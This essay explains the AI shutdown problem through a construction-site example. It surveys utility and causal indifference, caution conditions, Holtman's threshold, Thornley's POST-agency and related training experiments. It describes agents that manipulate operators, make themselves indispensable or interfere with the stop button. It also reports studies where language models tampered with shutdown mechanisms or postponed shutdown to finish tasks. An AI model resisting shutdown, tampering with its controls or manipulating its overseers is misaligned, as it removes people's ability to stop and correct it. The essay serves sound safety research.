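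The arrangement works best where the operator controls everything the agent has affected. A cloud provider can restore its own databases and delete a rented server, but it can't release the props in a trench or make a steel supplier return £8,000. Somebody on site has to undo physical work, and they may need knowledge that only the agent has.

The companion report leaves the retirement of agents to future research, which it says should include exporting or deleting data, revoking the agent's passwords and other credentials, ending its subagents and background tasks, and preserving the records that auditors need. On the building site, these steps would stop the purchasing program and keep its log. They wouldn't lower the panel, and they would protect the people in the trench only if the agent had recorded the order in which to release the props before anyone switched it off.

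## How does the shutdown objective affect the agent before the signal?

To shut down safely, the agent has to prepare many things before the stop signal, including the record of the trench props. After the signal, even an agent with a perfect shutdown utility function, U_S, can only choose among the actions still available. If it has put up a crane with no brake, it can only pick the least bad way to let go of the load.

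### Plans that people can cancel midway

Yudkowsky describes an AI whose owner tells it to paint a car pink. The AI builds microscopic machines that copy themselves and will then paint the car. If somebody presses the stop button at this point, a good shutdown function makes the AI suspend itself to disk and take no further action. The machines keep working, because they no longer depend on the AI.

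He calls a plan abortable if the agent can readily abort it so that the work so far and the abort step together have very little net effect on the world. An AI that plans this way builds a self-destruct mechanism into its machines from the start. When the abort signal comes, the AI triggers the mechanism, and all the machines, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves.

An abort function is harder to satisfy than a shutdown function, which in this example covers only what the AI itself does after the signal. To satisfy the abort function, the AI has to design the self-destruct mechanism before it builds the first machine, and make sure that every copy inherits it. If it waits for the signal before planning how to stop the machines, it may be unable to stop them. Aborting also differs from restoring the site after a stop, because the agent has already chosen a plan that leaves it little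 to undo.

Plans that prepare for a shutdown usually make an agent less effective at its normal work. A builder who might have to stop at any hour can pour concrete in small sections, so that an interruption never leaves a weak joint in the middle of a slab, but the job takes longer. Whether an agent accepts this kind of tradeoff depends on how its designer combines U_S, the shutdown utility function, with U_N, the normal utility function.

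### Why an indifferent agent refuses a brake

Suppose the building agent is about to put up a crane and could fit a brake that holds the load if commands stop. Fitting the brake takes time, which lowers expected U_N from 100 to 99. If somebody presses the button, the brake raises expected U_S from −60 to −10, because the load no longer falls.

Suppose the agent simply switches from U_N to U_S at the press, and the chance of a press is p whether or not the brake is fitted. The brake is then worth fitting when 50p is greater than 1 − p, so when p is at least about 2%. But this agent also has a motive to interfere with the button. With the brake fitted, it expects 99 without a press and −10 with one, so lowering the chance of a press by one percentage point is worth 1.09 to it, slightly more than the 1 it loses by fitting the brake if there is no press.

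Utility indifference removes that motive. Soares and colleagues adapted the technique, which Armstrong had proposed in 2010, to their three-step model. Let v_N(a₁) be the U_N that the agent expects after first action a₁ if nobody presses, and v_S(a₁) the U_S that it expects if somebody does. The designer adds a correcting term f to U_S:

f(a₁) = v_N(a₁) − v_S(a₁).

With the term f added, the agent expects v_S + f after a press, which equals the v_N it expects without one. The probability of a press therefore no longer affects its expected utility. Because f doesn't depend on the final action, the agent still ranks its options by U_S after the signal.

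| | No brake | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Expected U_N without a press | 100 | 99 |
| Expected U_S after a press | −60 | −10 |
| Correcting term f | 160 | 109 |
| Corrected total after a press | 100 | 99 |

The agent refuses the brake because doing so lowers U_S by 50 points but raises the correcting term by 51. Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper generalises this. If one first action beats another on v_N by any amount, the agent prefers it, however much worse it is on v_S. Changing −60 to −6 million would only raise f to 6,000,100.

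The content of U_S has no influence on the agent before the signal. Even if a designer listed every hazard on the site in U_S, the agent would still build as though nobody would ever press the button. The one benefit is that a badly written U_S can't do any harm at this stage.

Soares and colleagues thought this would be hard to fix. A pure U_N maximiser would refuse the brake, so an agent that must behave exactly like one until the signal has to refuse it too. Their fifth desideratum, that the agent should otherwise maximise U_N, therefore conflicts with the fourth, that it should keep its subagents stoppable. Nayebi later proved that no single reward function can satisfy all five desiderata across a class of problems in which the agent can, among other things, permanently replace its own rewards with a higher constant.

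The more recent method in *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) has the same gap. It lets the agent refuse changes to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty. It then scores each action by how well things would go if the agent refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent therefore accepts, and it gains nothing by tampering with the button. But because the scores assume the agent refuses to stop, the brake is useless, so leaving it off scores 100 plus the bonus and fitting it scores 99 plus the bonus. Hudson suggests that the original goal should include avoiding harm from shutdown, so on the building site U_N itself would have to reward safe stops.

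### Treating the signal as if it came from outside

Another flaw in the 2015 formula comes from the phrase "if nobody presses". Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the toss expects 5. If the agent instead builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so v_N rises to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely.

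*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) analyses a design that avoids this. Suppose a hidden mechanism rarely jams the button so that it can't go down, and just as rarely pushes it down by itself. The agent's utility counts only these cases, and is U_N when the mechanism jams the button and U_S when the mechanism pushes it. Nothing the agent does to the button or the people near it makes any difference in those cases, so the agent has no reason to press the button or protect it from being pressed. The arm is useless too, since the coin lands tails just as often when the button is jammed.

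With equal weights, and leaving out a constant factor, the agent maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)],

where "do" means that something outside the normal course of events sets the button. The crane with the brake scores 99 − 10 = 89, and the crane without it scores 100 − 60 = 40, so the agent fits the brake. In general, Taylor expects such an agent to gather resources that will be useful under either objective, and to put off important decisions until it knows which one applies.

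Taylor identifies two problems with this design. First, the agent considers only rare cases in which whether the button goes down has nothing to do with what people want. If the site manager is walking towards the button and somebody offers the agent a bet on whether it will go down, the agent ignores her approach and may accept terrible odds. Second, people who press the button and find it jammed may try something more drastic, such as bombs. That would reduce U_N, so the agent has a reason to prevent it, perhaps by manipulating them beforehand.

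A similar problem can arise from U_S, because causal indifference lets U_S influence the agent before the signal, whether U_S is good or bad. When the hidden mechanism pushes the button down, nobody wanted a shutdown, so people will probably try to restart the agent. If U_S rewards the agent for staying off all year, the agent has a reason to build its guard program while it is still doing normal work.

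Other choices of U_S also affect what the agent does before the signal. If U_S rewards the agent for restoring the site, each wall it builds lowers its expected U_S, so it may prefer to build very little. If U_S penalises only departures from what would happen if the agent vanished at the signal, vanishing scores 0 with or without a brake. The brake then adds nothing to U_S and lowers U_N by 1 point, so even a causally indifferent agent refuses it. The figures of −60 and −10 come from a U_S that counts a falling panel as bad in itself.

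### How much preparation is enough?

The scale of U_S does not affect the agent's behavior after the signal, but under causal indifference it determines how much U_N the agent will give up before it. Suppose the designer multiplies U_S by a positive constant k, and the agent can take three precautions, one after another.

| Precaution | Cost in U_N | Gain in U_S | The agent pays if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|
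| Fit the brake | 1 | 50 | 0.02 |
| Add a second brake | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Stop work every hour to test both brakes | 40 | 1 | 40 |

At k = 1 the agent fits one brake, and at k = 3 it fits two. At k = 50 it also stops every hour to test them, which leaves 49 of the original 100 points of U_N. A designer who has ranked every possible shutdown from best to worst still can't tell from that ranking which k to choose.

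The designer can also adjust the weights of the two cases, giving U_N a weight of q and U_S a weight of 1 − q. The agent then refuses the brake once q is above about 98%. Taylor notes that a q very close to 1 brings back a form of utility indifference. Matching the weights to the actual chance of a press seems natural, since precautions matter more when a stop is likely. But if that chance is 1%, q is 99% and the agent refuses the brake. This may be reasonable if −60 represents a broken panel, but if it represents a dead worker, the designer has probably set the scale of U_S too low.

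An enormous k could make the agent spend valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down if asked. Soares and colleagues give this warning in a footnote about an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs".

Carey and Everitt's guarantee for causal indifference has this difficulty. In their U_S, k is the penalty for not shutting down. To ensure that the agent always obeys, k must be larger than twice the best expected U_N divided by the chance that a disobedient policy fails to shut down. If the best expected U_N is 100, k must be above 20,000 to rule out a policy with a 1% chance of failure, and above 200 million to rule out one with a one-in-a-million chance. The proof works because the model has a limited number of policies and at least one of them never fails. On a real site every plan has some chance of failing, so no k is large enough for the guarantee,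 and an agent with a huge k will keep spending resources on ever smaller reductions in that chance.

Holtman describes a related problem with protecting the agent's objective. He tried a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, including the part that governs shutdown. The penalty made the agent much harder to bribe. But he warns that in a world as complicated as ours, an agent with too large a penalty would divert many resources to protecting itself from unlikely hazards such as giant meteorites. It would also be easy to blackmail. In his car factory example, anybody who threatened to alter the reward function unless the agent handed over two cars would get the cars, even if the threat was hardly credible.

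### Agents that make themselves indispensable

An agent can obey every stop signal and still create a situation in which no sensible person would send one. Suppose the building agent removes the pump's float switch, so that only the agent can keep the trench dry, and the project then goes badly. On a scale where 0 is a neutral outcome for the people involved, letting the agent continue scores −20 and stopping it scores −50. The site manager can see both figures, so she doesn't press the stop button.

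Carey and Everitt rule this out by requiring the agent to be cautious. If W is the people's own utility, an agent is cautious when

E[W | do(shutdown)] ≥ 0,

so that shutting it down doesn't leave people below the neutral level on average. The agent that removed the float switch fails this test, since stopping it is worth −50. A cautious agent would have left the switch in place or trained somebody to run the pump.

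The test compares shutdown with the neutral level, not with how well things would have gone if the agent had continued. If continuing is worth 80 and stopping is worth 5, the agent still counts as cautious, even though people lose 75 points by stopping it and may be very reluctant to do so. The average can also hide a serious risk. A 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −90 average to 0.09, which passes the test. Carey and Everitt assume that W already includes any aversion to risk, which somebody would have to put there.

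The condition also requires knowledge of human values, because W is what people really want. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who could write W down might build an agent that maximises it, and would have much less use for a stop button. They suggest approximating caution with penalties, such as attainable utility preservation, that favour small or reversible effects. This kind of penalty might well discourage the agent from removing the float switch, but it doesn't distinguish harmful dependences from useful ones.

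Neither form of indifference makes an agent cautious by itself. Carey and Everitt's result for utility indifference assumes that every available policy is cautious, and their result for causal indifference assumes that the best-scoring policies are cautious. Their U_S wouldn't give the agent a reason to fit the brake, since a crane that has dropped its load still counts as shut down. They also give an example in which both kinds of agent manipulate their operator because doing so increases U_N. The operator may then fail to ask for a shutdown he would have wanted, and his expected utility is −0.25, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

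### Holtman's threshold

Holtman starts from a version of utility indifference and adds a minimum standard for shutdown. In his car factory example, the signal tells the agent to switch to electric cars. A correcting term then adds the U_N that the agent could have earned by carrying on and subtracts the U_S that it can expect from then on. Until the signal, the agent plans more or less as though it will pursue U_N forever. In one simulation, the agent could predict exactly when the signal would come, yet it stopped production just beforehand to improve the petrol line and never used the improvement.

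He then tested whether the agent would preserve equipment that it needed only after the signal. In the simulation, the agent would lose the ability to make electric cars at step 10 unless it made one fewer petrol car at step 3. With the correcting term alone, the agent didn't prevent the loss, so it could make electric cars for only three steps after the signal.

To remedy this, Holtman penalizes the agent 10,000 points whenever the U_S it could obtain after a switch falls below a threshold. With this penalty, the agent gave up the petrol car and kept its electric production. He proposes a sixth desideratum to cover this problem, that the agent should maintain the sensors and actuators it needs for a minimally successful shutdown.

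Suppose the threshold on the building site is −20. Without a brake on the crane, U_S is −60 and the agent incurs the penalty, so it fits a brake and raises U_S to −10. It doesn't add a second brake, because it gets no credit for exceeding the threshold. Using a threshold avoids the endless checking that a huge k produces, but it requires the values of U_S to be meaningful in absolute terms. If the designer sets the threshold at −5, the agent fits the second brake as well. If the threshold is out of reach, the agent incurs the penalty whatever it does and has no reason to fit even the first brake.

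Wentworth objected that Holtman's agent would still build successors that nobody can stop. He imagined a choice between a machine that makes petrol cars forever and one that switches to electric cars when somebody presses the button. An agent that plans to pursue U_N forever prefers the first machine, because petrol cars earn more. His objection seems right if the agent has only the correcting term. The penalty would reverse the choice if the first machine brought the expected U_S below the threshold. In Holtman's simulations, a stoppable assembly line stops only when the agent tells it to. The agent was indifferent between stoppable and unstoppable lines without the penalty, and chose the stoppable one with it.

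This protection extends only to what U_S measures. If a subagent makes petrol engines instead of whole cars, U_S doesn't count its output and so gives the agent no reason to make it stoppable. Holtman still expects capable agents to prefer subagents they can redirect, since their own plans may change. He also considers adding penalties to U_S for unstoppable subagents, but these would need watertight definitions of "stopped" and of a subagent that the agent created. He imagines that the agent has founded and subsidised a hobby club for people who enjoy building petrol engines. After the signal the agent should presumably end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it may disband the club, or whether it must stop the members from starting another with their own money. He suggests property rights as a starting point for deciding such cases.

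His proof that the agent is corrigible assumes that its best action always leaves its reward function intact, which excludes some of the cases in Nayebi's theorem. The designer also has to finish writing U_S before the agent starts work.

### Two negotiators inside one agent

In 2024 John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed dividing the agent's decisions between two internal parts. One part maximises U_N and plans as though nobody will press the button, while the other maximises U_S and plans as though somebody will. Each can veto any action, and if they disagree the agent takes a default action that its designers chose in advance. Both parts plan as though nothing in the world can influence the state of the button.

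The two parts first agree that whichever is wrong about whether the button will be pressed will hand over all control to the other. Each accepts because it expects to be right. The shutdown part therefore makes all the decisions after the signal. Before the signal, the agent takes an action other than the default only if both parts expect to do at least as well as they would under the default.

Suppose the default is to leave the crane unbuilt, which gives a U_N of 0. The site already has an unsafe trench, so the default has a U_S of −20. The shutdown part vetoes a crane without a brake, which would lower U_S to −60. It accepts a crane with a brake, which would raise U_S to −10 because the agent could use the crane to make the trench safe. Multiplying U_S by 1,000 changes neither comparison with the default, so the veto removes the problem of choosing k.

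The agent's behavior before the signal depends on the choice of default. If the default has a U_S of 0, the shutdown part vetoes both cranes and nothing gets built. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the agent will never act unless it can achieve a higher U_S than the default gives. If the default has a U_S of −70, neither part has reason to veto, and they have to negotiate over the brake. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of the bargaining power to the normal part, so that people can see how the system behaves when it is mostly pursuing U_N. The agent might then leave the brake off.

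Readers of the proposal objected that each part is certain about something that is in doubt, and that this error may spread to its other beliefs. One reader pointed out that the agent would bet heavily that the button's state is independent of anybody pressing it, which is also Taylor's first objection to causal indifference. Wentworth replied that the parts only act as though these things were true, and that he expects corrigible agents to be inefficient in some ways. He suggested adding a third part with accurate beliefs, which would profit from the others' mistaken bets until the odds became sensible. He didn't know whether this would give the agent a new reason to interfere with the button.

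If people can press the button at any time, the design needs a separate shutdown part for every moment when the first press might come. Each part checks that the agent could stop acceptably at that moment, which comes close to requiring an abortable plan. These checks may also rule out ordinary work. One reader worried that the part for a press at the next step would block any action that makes things worse now but better later. Wentworth answered that this depends on U_S, which needn't penalise the same things as U_N. On the building site, a U_S that penalises every open trench would stop the agent from digging foundations, while one that penalises only trenches likely to collapse would let it dig as long as it put the props in first.

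## Can an agent be made to stop without a shutdown utility function?

The shutdown utility function, U_S, is so hard to write that several researchers have looked for designs without it. In these designs, something else must determine what happens to the panel, the pump and the purchasing program. It may be a fixed piece of code or, in a language model, the wording of a request.

### A routine that overrides the agent

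The most direct replacement for a shutdown utility function is code that takes control when the stop signal arrives and carries out steps the designers wrote beforehand. These steps don't depend on the agent's goals, so an error in the goals can't affect them.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) demonstrates the advantage with a small game. A human advises an AI system, which chooses between a safe option worth 1 point and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows the risky option's actual value. In 10% of games, a sign error makes the system value the risky option at 2 or 54, so it takes that option whatever the human advises. The human therefore loses 50 points in 5% of games, which averages 2.5 points per game across all games. No game can earn more than 2 points, so the human loses on average.

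Adding a shutdown option doesn't help if the system may decline it, because the faulty version will decline it. If the designers hard-code the system to obey, the human can recommend the safe option and order a shutdown whenever the system tries to take the risky one. Shutting down is worth 0, so this strategy earns 1 point in 90% of games and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average.

The human loses on average again if the faulty system can find a way to act that gives nobody the chance to order a shutdown. Carey therefore wants a shutdown module that is small and simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it, even if the programmers have made large mistakes elsewhere.

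In Carey's game, shutting down takes one action and leads to an off state where nothing further happens. On the building site, a module that only cuts the power amounts to option A, which may drop the panel. A module that lowers the panel before cutting the power has to read the load sensor, allow for the wind and find clear ground. These tasks make the code longer and harder to verify, and make it depend on sensors that may be part of what has gone wrong. A crane manufacturer could probably write and verify such a routine for one model of crane, but nobody can write one in advance for equipment the agent has not yet acquired.

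Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) allows a more elaborate override. The designers write an interruption policy, a rule that determines the agent's actions throughout the interruption, so the policy could take the crane through a complete landing. Gunter and colleagues describe the aim of this work as making learning agents that don't resist when people modify their actions, and shutting down can be one of the modified actions. But in Gunter and colleagues' own model, the agent itself chooses to shut down.

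On the building site, an agent that carries out its own shutdown can use everything it has learned about the trench props, but people may no longer trust that knowledge. An interruption policy avoids that problem but can use only what the designers put into it. Because it doesn't search for better plans, it won't invent a guard program to keep itself off, but it also won't find another way to make the load safe if the hoist jams.

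### Ranking objectives, or replacing the goal

Nayebi's 2025 framework gives the agent several objectives in strict order, with obedience to the off switch at the top, avoiding side effects lower down and the task last. If obeying means taking the action OFF at once, no amount of damage from a falling panel can justify a ten-minute delay. The penalty for side effects may still influence what the agent does before the stop signal, such as whether it fits a brake. A designer could also define OFF as a routine that lowers the load and then cuts the power. Someone would have to write that routine, but the ranking would then protect all of it.

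Hudson's corrigibility transformation treats shutdown as one kind of goal change, so the agent's behaviour after the signal depends on the new goal it has accepted. People could write that goal at the time of the stop. For example, a site manager who can see the panel could tell the agent to lower it, stop the purchasing program and switch off. She would know more about the situation than any designer did a year earlier. But she may have only seconds to write, and the agent will pursue a badly worded goal as capably as it pursued the old one. For emergencies she would need a goal written in advance, and writing it raises the same problems as writing U_S.

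### Agents with no preference about when they stop

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. A history is everything the agent goes through before shutdown, and its length is the number of steps it contains.

"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. For example, an agent that earns money for its user might always choose the more profitable of two histories of the same length, but choose at random between earning $1 in one day and $3 in two days. It would still choose at random if the $3 became $3 million. No utility function that gives each history a single number can produce this pattern. If $1 in one day had the same number as $3 in two days, it would have a lower number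 than $3 million in two days, so the agent would always choose the $3 million.

An agent can rarely choose the exact length of its history, because its actions only make an early or late shutdown more likely. Thornley proves that an agent with these preferences never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another, provided it also meets some conditions he expects of any competent agent. In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips would have to give up one paperclip to resist shutdown, so it doesn't resist.

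| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting produces 1.8 on average and allowing it produces 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the two choices at each length separately. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both cases, so it allows shutdown. The argument holds only if resisting uses up resources such as time, energy or computing power, which Thornley thinks it does in almost all situations.

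The agent therefore lets the signal arrive, but the theory doesn't cover what the agent does next, because the agent's history ends when the signal arrives. Thornley suggests that designers can define shutdown as receiving a specific signal telling the agent to shut itself down, so that the agent still avoids accidents. If a collision with a car counted as shutdown, a rubbish-collecting robot would give up nothing to avoid one. If only the signal counts, a collision makes the rest of the history worse without shortening it. In Thornley's example, where the signal is certain to come at step 5, crossing through traffic is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 3, so the robot waits.

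Under the same definition, the building agent's history ends when the site manager presses the button, while the panel is still in the air. Another part of the design, such as a fixed routine, has to make the agent stop safely after the signal.

Thornley leaves the agent's preferences between histories of equal length almost entirely open, so a designer could also use them to make the agent care about the panel. Of two histories that end at noon, the agent could prefer the one in which the crane has a brake when the signal comes. Thornley also derives a stronger condition, under which the agent adds up its expected utility at each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. If the signal comes either at noon or never, the earlier figures for the brake give the same sum as under causal indifference, so the agent fits the brake.

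But the figures for a stop at noon came from U_S. If the agent counts only what it achieves before the signal, as in Thornley's examples, the brake lowers its utility at every length, so the agent refuses it. The designer also has to decide how a point of utility at one length compares with a point at another. Thornley would settle this by training the agent to be indifferent between certain gambles, but someone has to choose those gambles, as with the scale k.

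### Theft, subagents and other things that outlast the agent

In another of Thornley's cases, an agent can earn $1 for its user honestly or steal $2. Either way, it will earn another $100 if nobody shuts it down first. The chance of an early shutdown is 1% after honest work and 99% after theft, so honest work is worth about $100 on average and theft about $3. But the agent steals, because theft brings in a dollar more whether or not the shutdown comes early. Thornley replies that the agent still lets people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to avoid theft. This reply is reasonable for stolen money, which somebody can pay back, but weaker when a panel has fallen on someone.

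Thornley also thinks subagents are a manageable problem. An agent that copies itself passes on its lack of preference about shutdown. The agent would probably need a new training process to build a capable helper without this trait, and people could watch for that. This argument doesn't cover the purchasing program, which is neither a copy nor a trained agent and would keep running after the signal.

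Thornley's agent shares the flaw that led an indifferent agent to build a button-pressing arm. Before a coin toss, it would build a robot that prevents its shutdown if the toss brings good news, as long as the robot costs nothing. In his example, a cost of $1 deters it. If an agent does build such a robot, he expects the agent to do so in the cheapest way, which people will probably notice easily.

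### What training has achieved

One attraction of Thornley's proposal is that trainers can easily observe when a history ended and reward the agent accordingly. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They ran each agent repeatedly in the same setting and lowered its reward when it chose a history length it had chosen before. The agent couldn't remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy was to choose a length at random.

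In the first experiment, small agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button that delayed shutdown. The researchers measured neutrality on a scale from 0, for an agent that always chose the same episode length, to 1, for an agent that chose both lengths equally often. Conventionally trained agents scored 0. The new agents scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. They also collected 74% of the coin value available at their chosen length, compared with 67% and 64% for the conventional agents.

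The team's first report, in April 2026, also described near-maximum neutrality in a language model. The researchers later found that the order of the options had caused part of their language-model results, so they repeated the work with larger models and random ordering. The October update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* covers four models. In a typical prompt, the model chose between shutdown after 50,000 timesteps and shutdown after 100,000, and between a stronger and a weaker piece of work. After the new training, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, while conventionally trained versions scored below 0.06. The models with the new training nearly always chose the stronger work, but so did the untrained models.

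In a harder test, the models could make a late shutdown more likely, but only by doing worse work no matter when shutdown came. Conventionally trained versions of the model Qwen3-14B made this trade in 87% of their answers, and the new versions in 68%. Across the four models, the reduction ranged from 5 to 20 percentage points. When the trade offered little gain, the reduction ranged from 17 to 27 points. So the training changed behaviour in the intended direction, even in a kind of choice the models had not practised. But on the main test, the new versions of all four models still made the trade in about two-thirds of their answers or more.

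Neither experiment tests how an agent wraps up its work when it shuts down. On the grid, shutdown ends the run. In the prompts, shutdown is a number of timesteps in a hypothetical choice, and the model has no real work to wrap up.

### Language models that receive the signal in words

A person can tell a language model to stop in an ordinary sentence, and the model's interpretation of that sentence takes the place of U_S. *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, 2026) examines what happens when such a request interrupts a task. According to Biyani and colleagues, the shutdown mechanism was part of the models' environment, and some models tampered with it in order to finish. This kind of test measures whether the mechanism still works, but not the condition in which the model leaves its task.

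Unclear instructions may explain much of this behaviour. In a July 2025 forum post, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that clearer instructions removed the resistance. If a model's instructions are both to finish its task and to allow shutdown, they also need to specify which comes first. An operator can do that in one sentence, but that sentence doesn't cover whether the model should save its files or close a background program before it stops.

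Biyani and colleagues inserted each of six shutdown requests at ten points in every recorded task. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check the operator's signature. The low failure rates in their main tests came from runs with this signature check. The researchers also ran tests without it, and hid fake stop requests in files and database results that the models read. The table gives the results for one set of command-line tasks.

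| Model | Failed to obey genuine requests, with signature check | Failed to obey, without signature check | Fake requests that stopped the model, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

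Without a way to check signatures, models that readily obeyed genuine requests also tended to obey fake ones. Obeying a fake request does little harm if the model leaves its work in a safe state, but it could kill someone if the model stops controlling a crane. The better a model's shutdown behaviour is, the more readily its operators can let it stop when a request is doubtful.

The study couldn't test that behaviour because the researchers blocked the models' commands and never interrupted a live process. A model that answered TERMINATE had no running program to leave behind, and the researchers note that the answer doesn't establish a lasting shutdown.

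Some of the reasons models gave for continuing concern how to end the work. In tests on software repairs, 14% of the non-compliant responses described the task as nearly finished. Some models treated a warning about the computing budget as a reason to hurry. In recorded sessions with real developers, 18.5% of the non-compliant responses chose the command for postponing shutdown even though they accepted the request and mentioned no unfinished work. Those models may have misunderstood the command. A model's stated reason may differ from the real cause of its behaviour. In the software repairs, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason.

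### Could one specification suit every stop?

The six requests also give different reasons for stopping, and each reason suggests a different way to finish. If production systems have failed and need the computing power, the model should release it at once. If a team has cancelled the task, the finished changes are no longer needed, but the team may want the model to close any temporary servers it started. If the model is warned that 95% of the budget is spent, it can still save a short record of its work. Yet five of the six requests tell the model to terminate immediately, so a model that first issued commands to close servers or save a record would count as non-compliant.

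Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to the circumstances, which allows for such differences. A single specification that refers to the circumstances could still cover every case. For example, "leave nothing dangerous running" applies to both a crane and a program that sorts files. But the agent then has to judge what is dangerous, perhaps within seconds, and perhaps with the same faulty model of the world that made people stop it. A separate routine for each kind of equipment requires less judgement but fails in any situation the designers didn't foresee.

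Training an agent on examples of good shutdowns would leave gaps too. Thorstad sets out a 2023 argument by Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that leads to ideal behaviour in training. Those functions can still differ in situations the agent never met in training, and Krakovna and Kramar construct one in which most of them don't favour shutdown.

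Similar reasoning applies to how an agent shuts down. If it has practised stopping only while sorting files, many rules fit its training equally well, and they may require different actions when a concrete panel is in the air. These rules may not be equally likely, since training tends to favour simpler ones, as Thornley argues in defence of his own proposal. But "stop sending commands" is a very simple rule that works perfectly for sorting files, and an agent that learned it would drop the panel.
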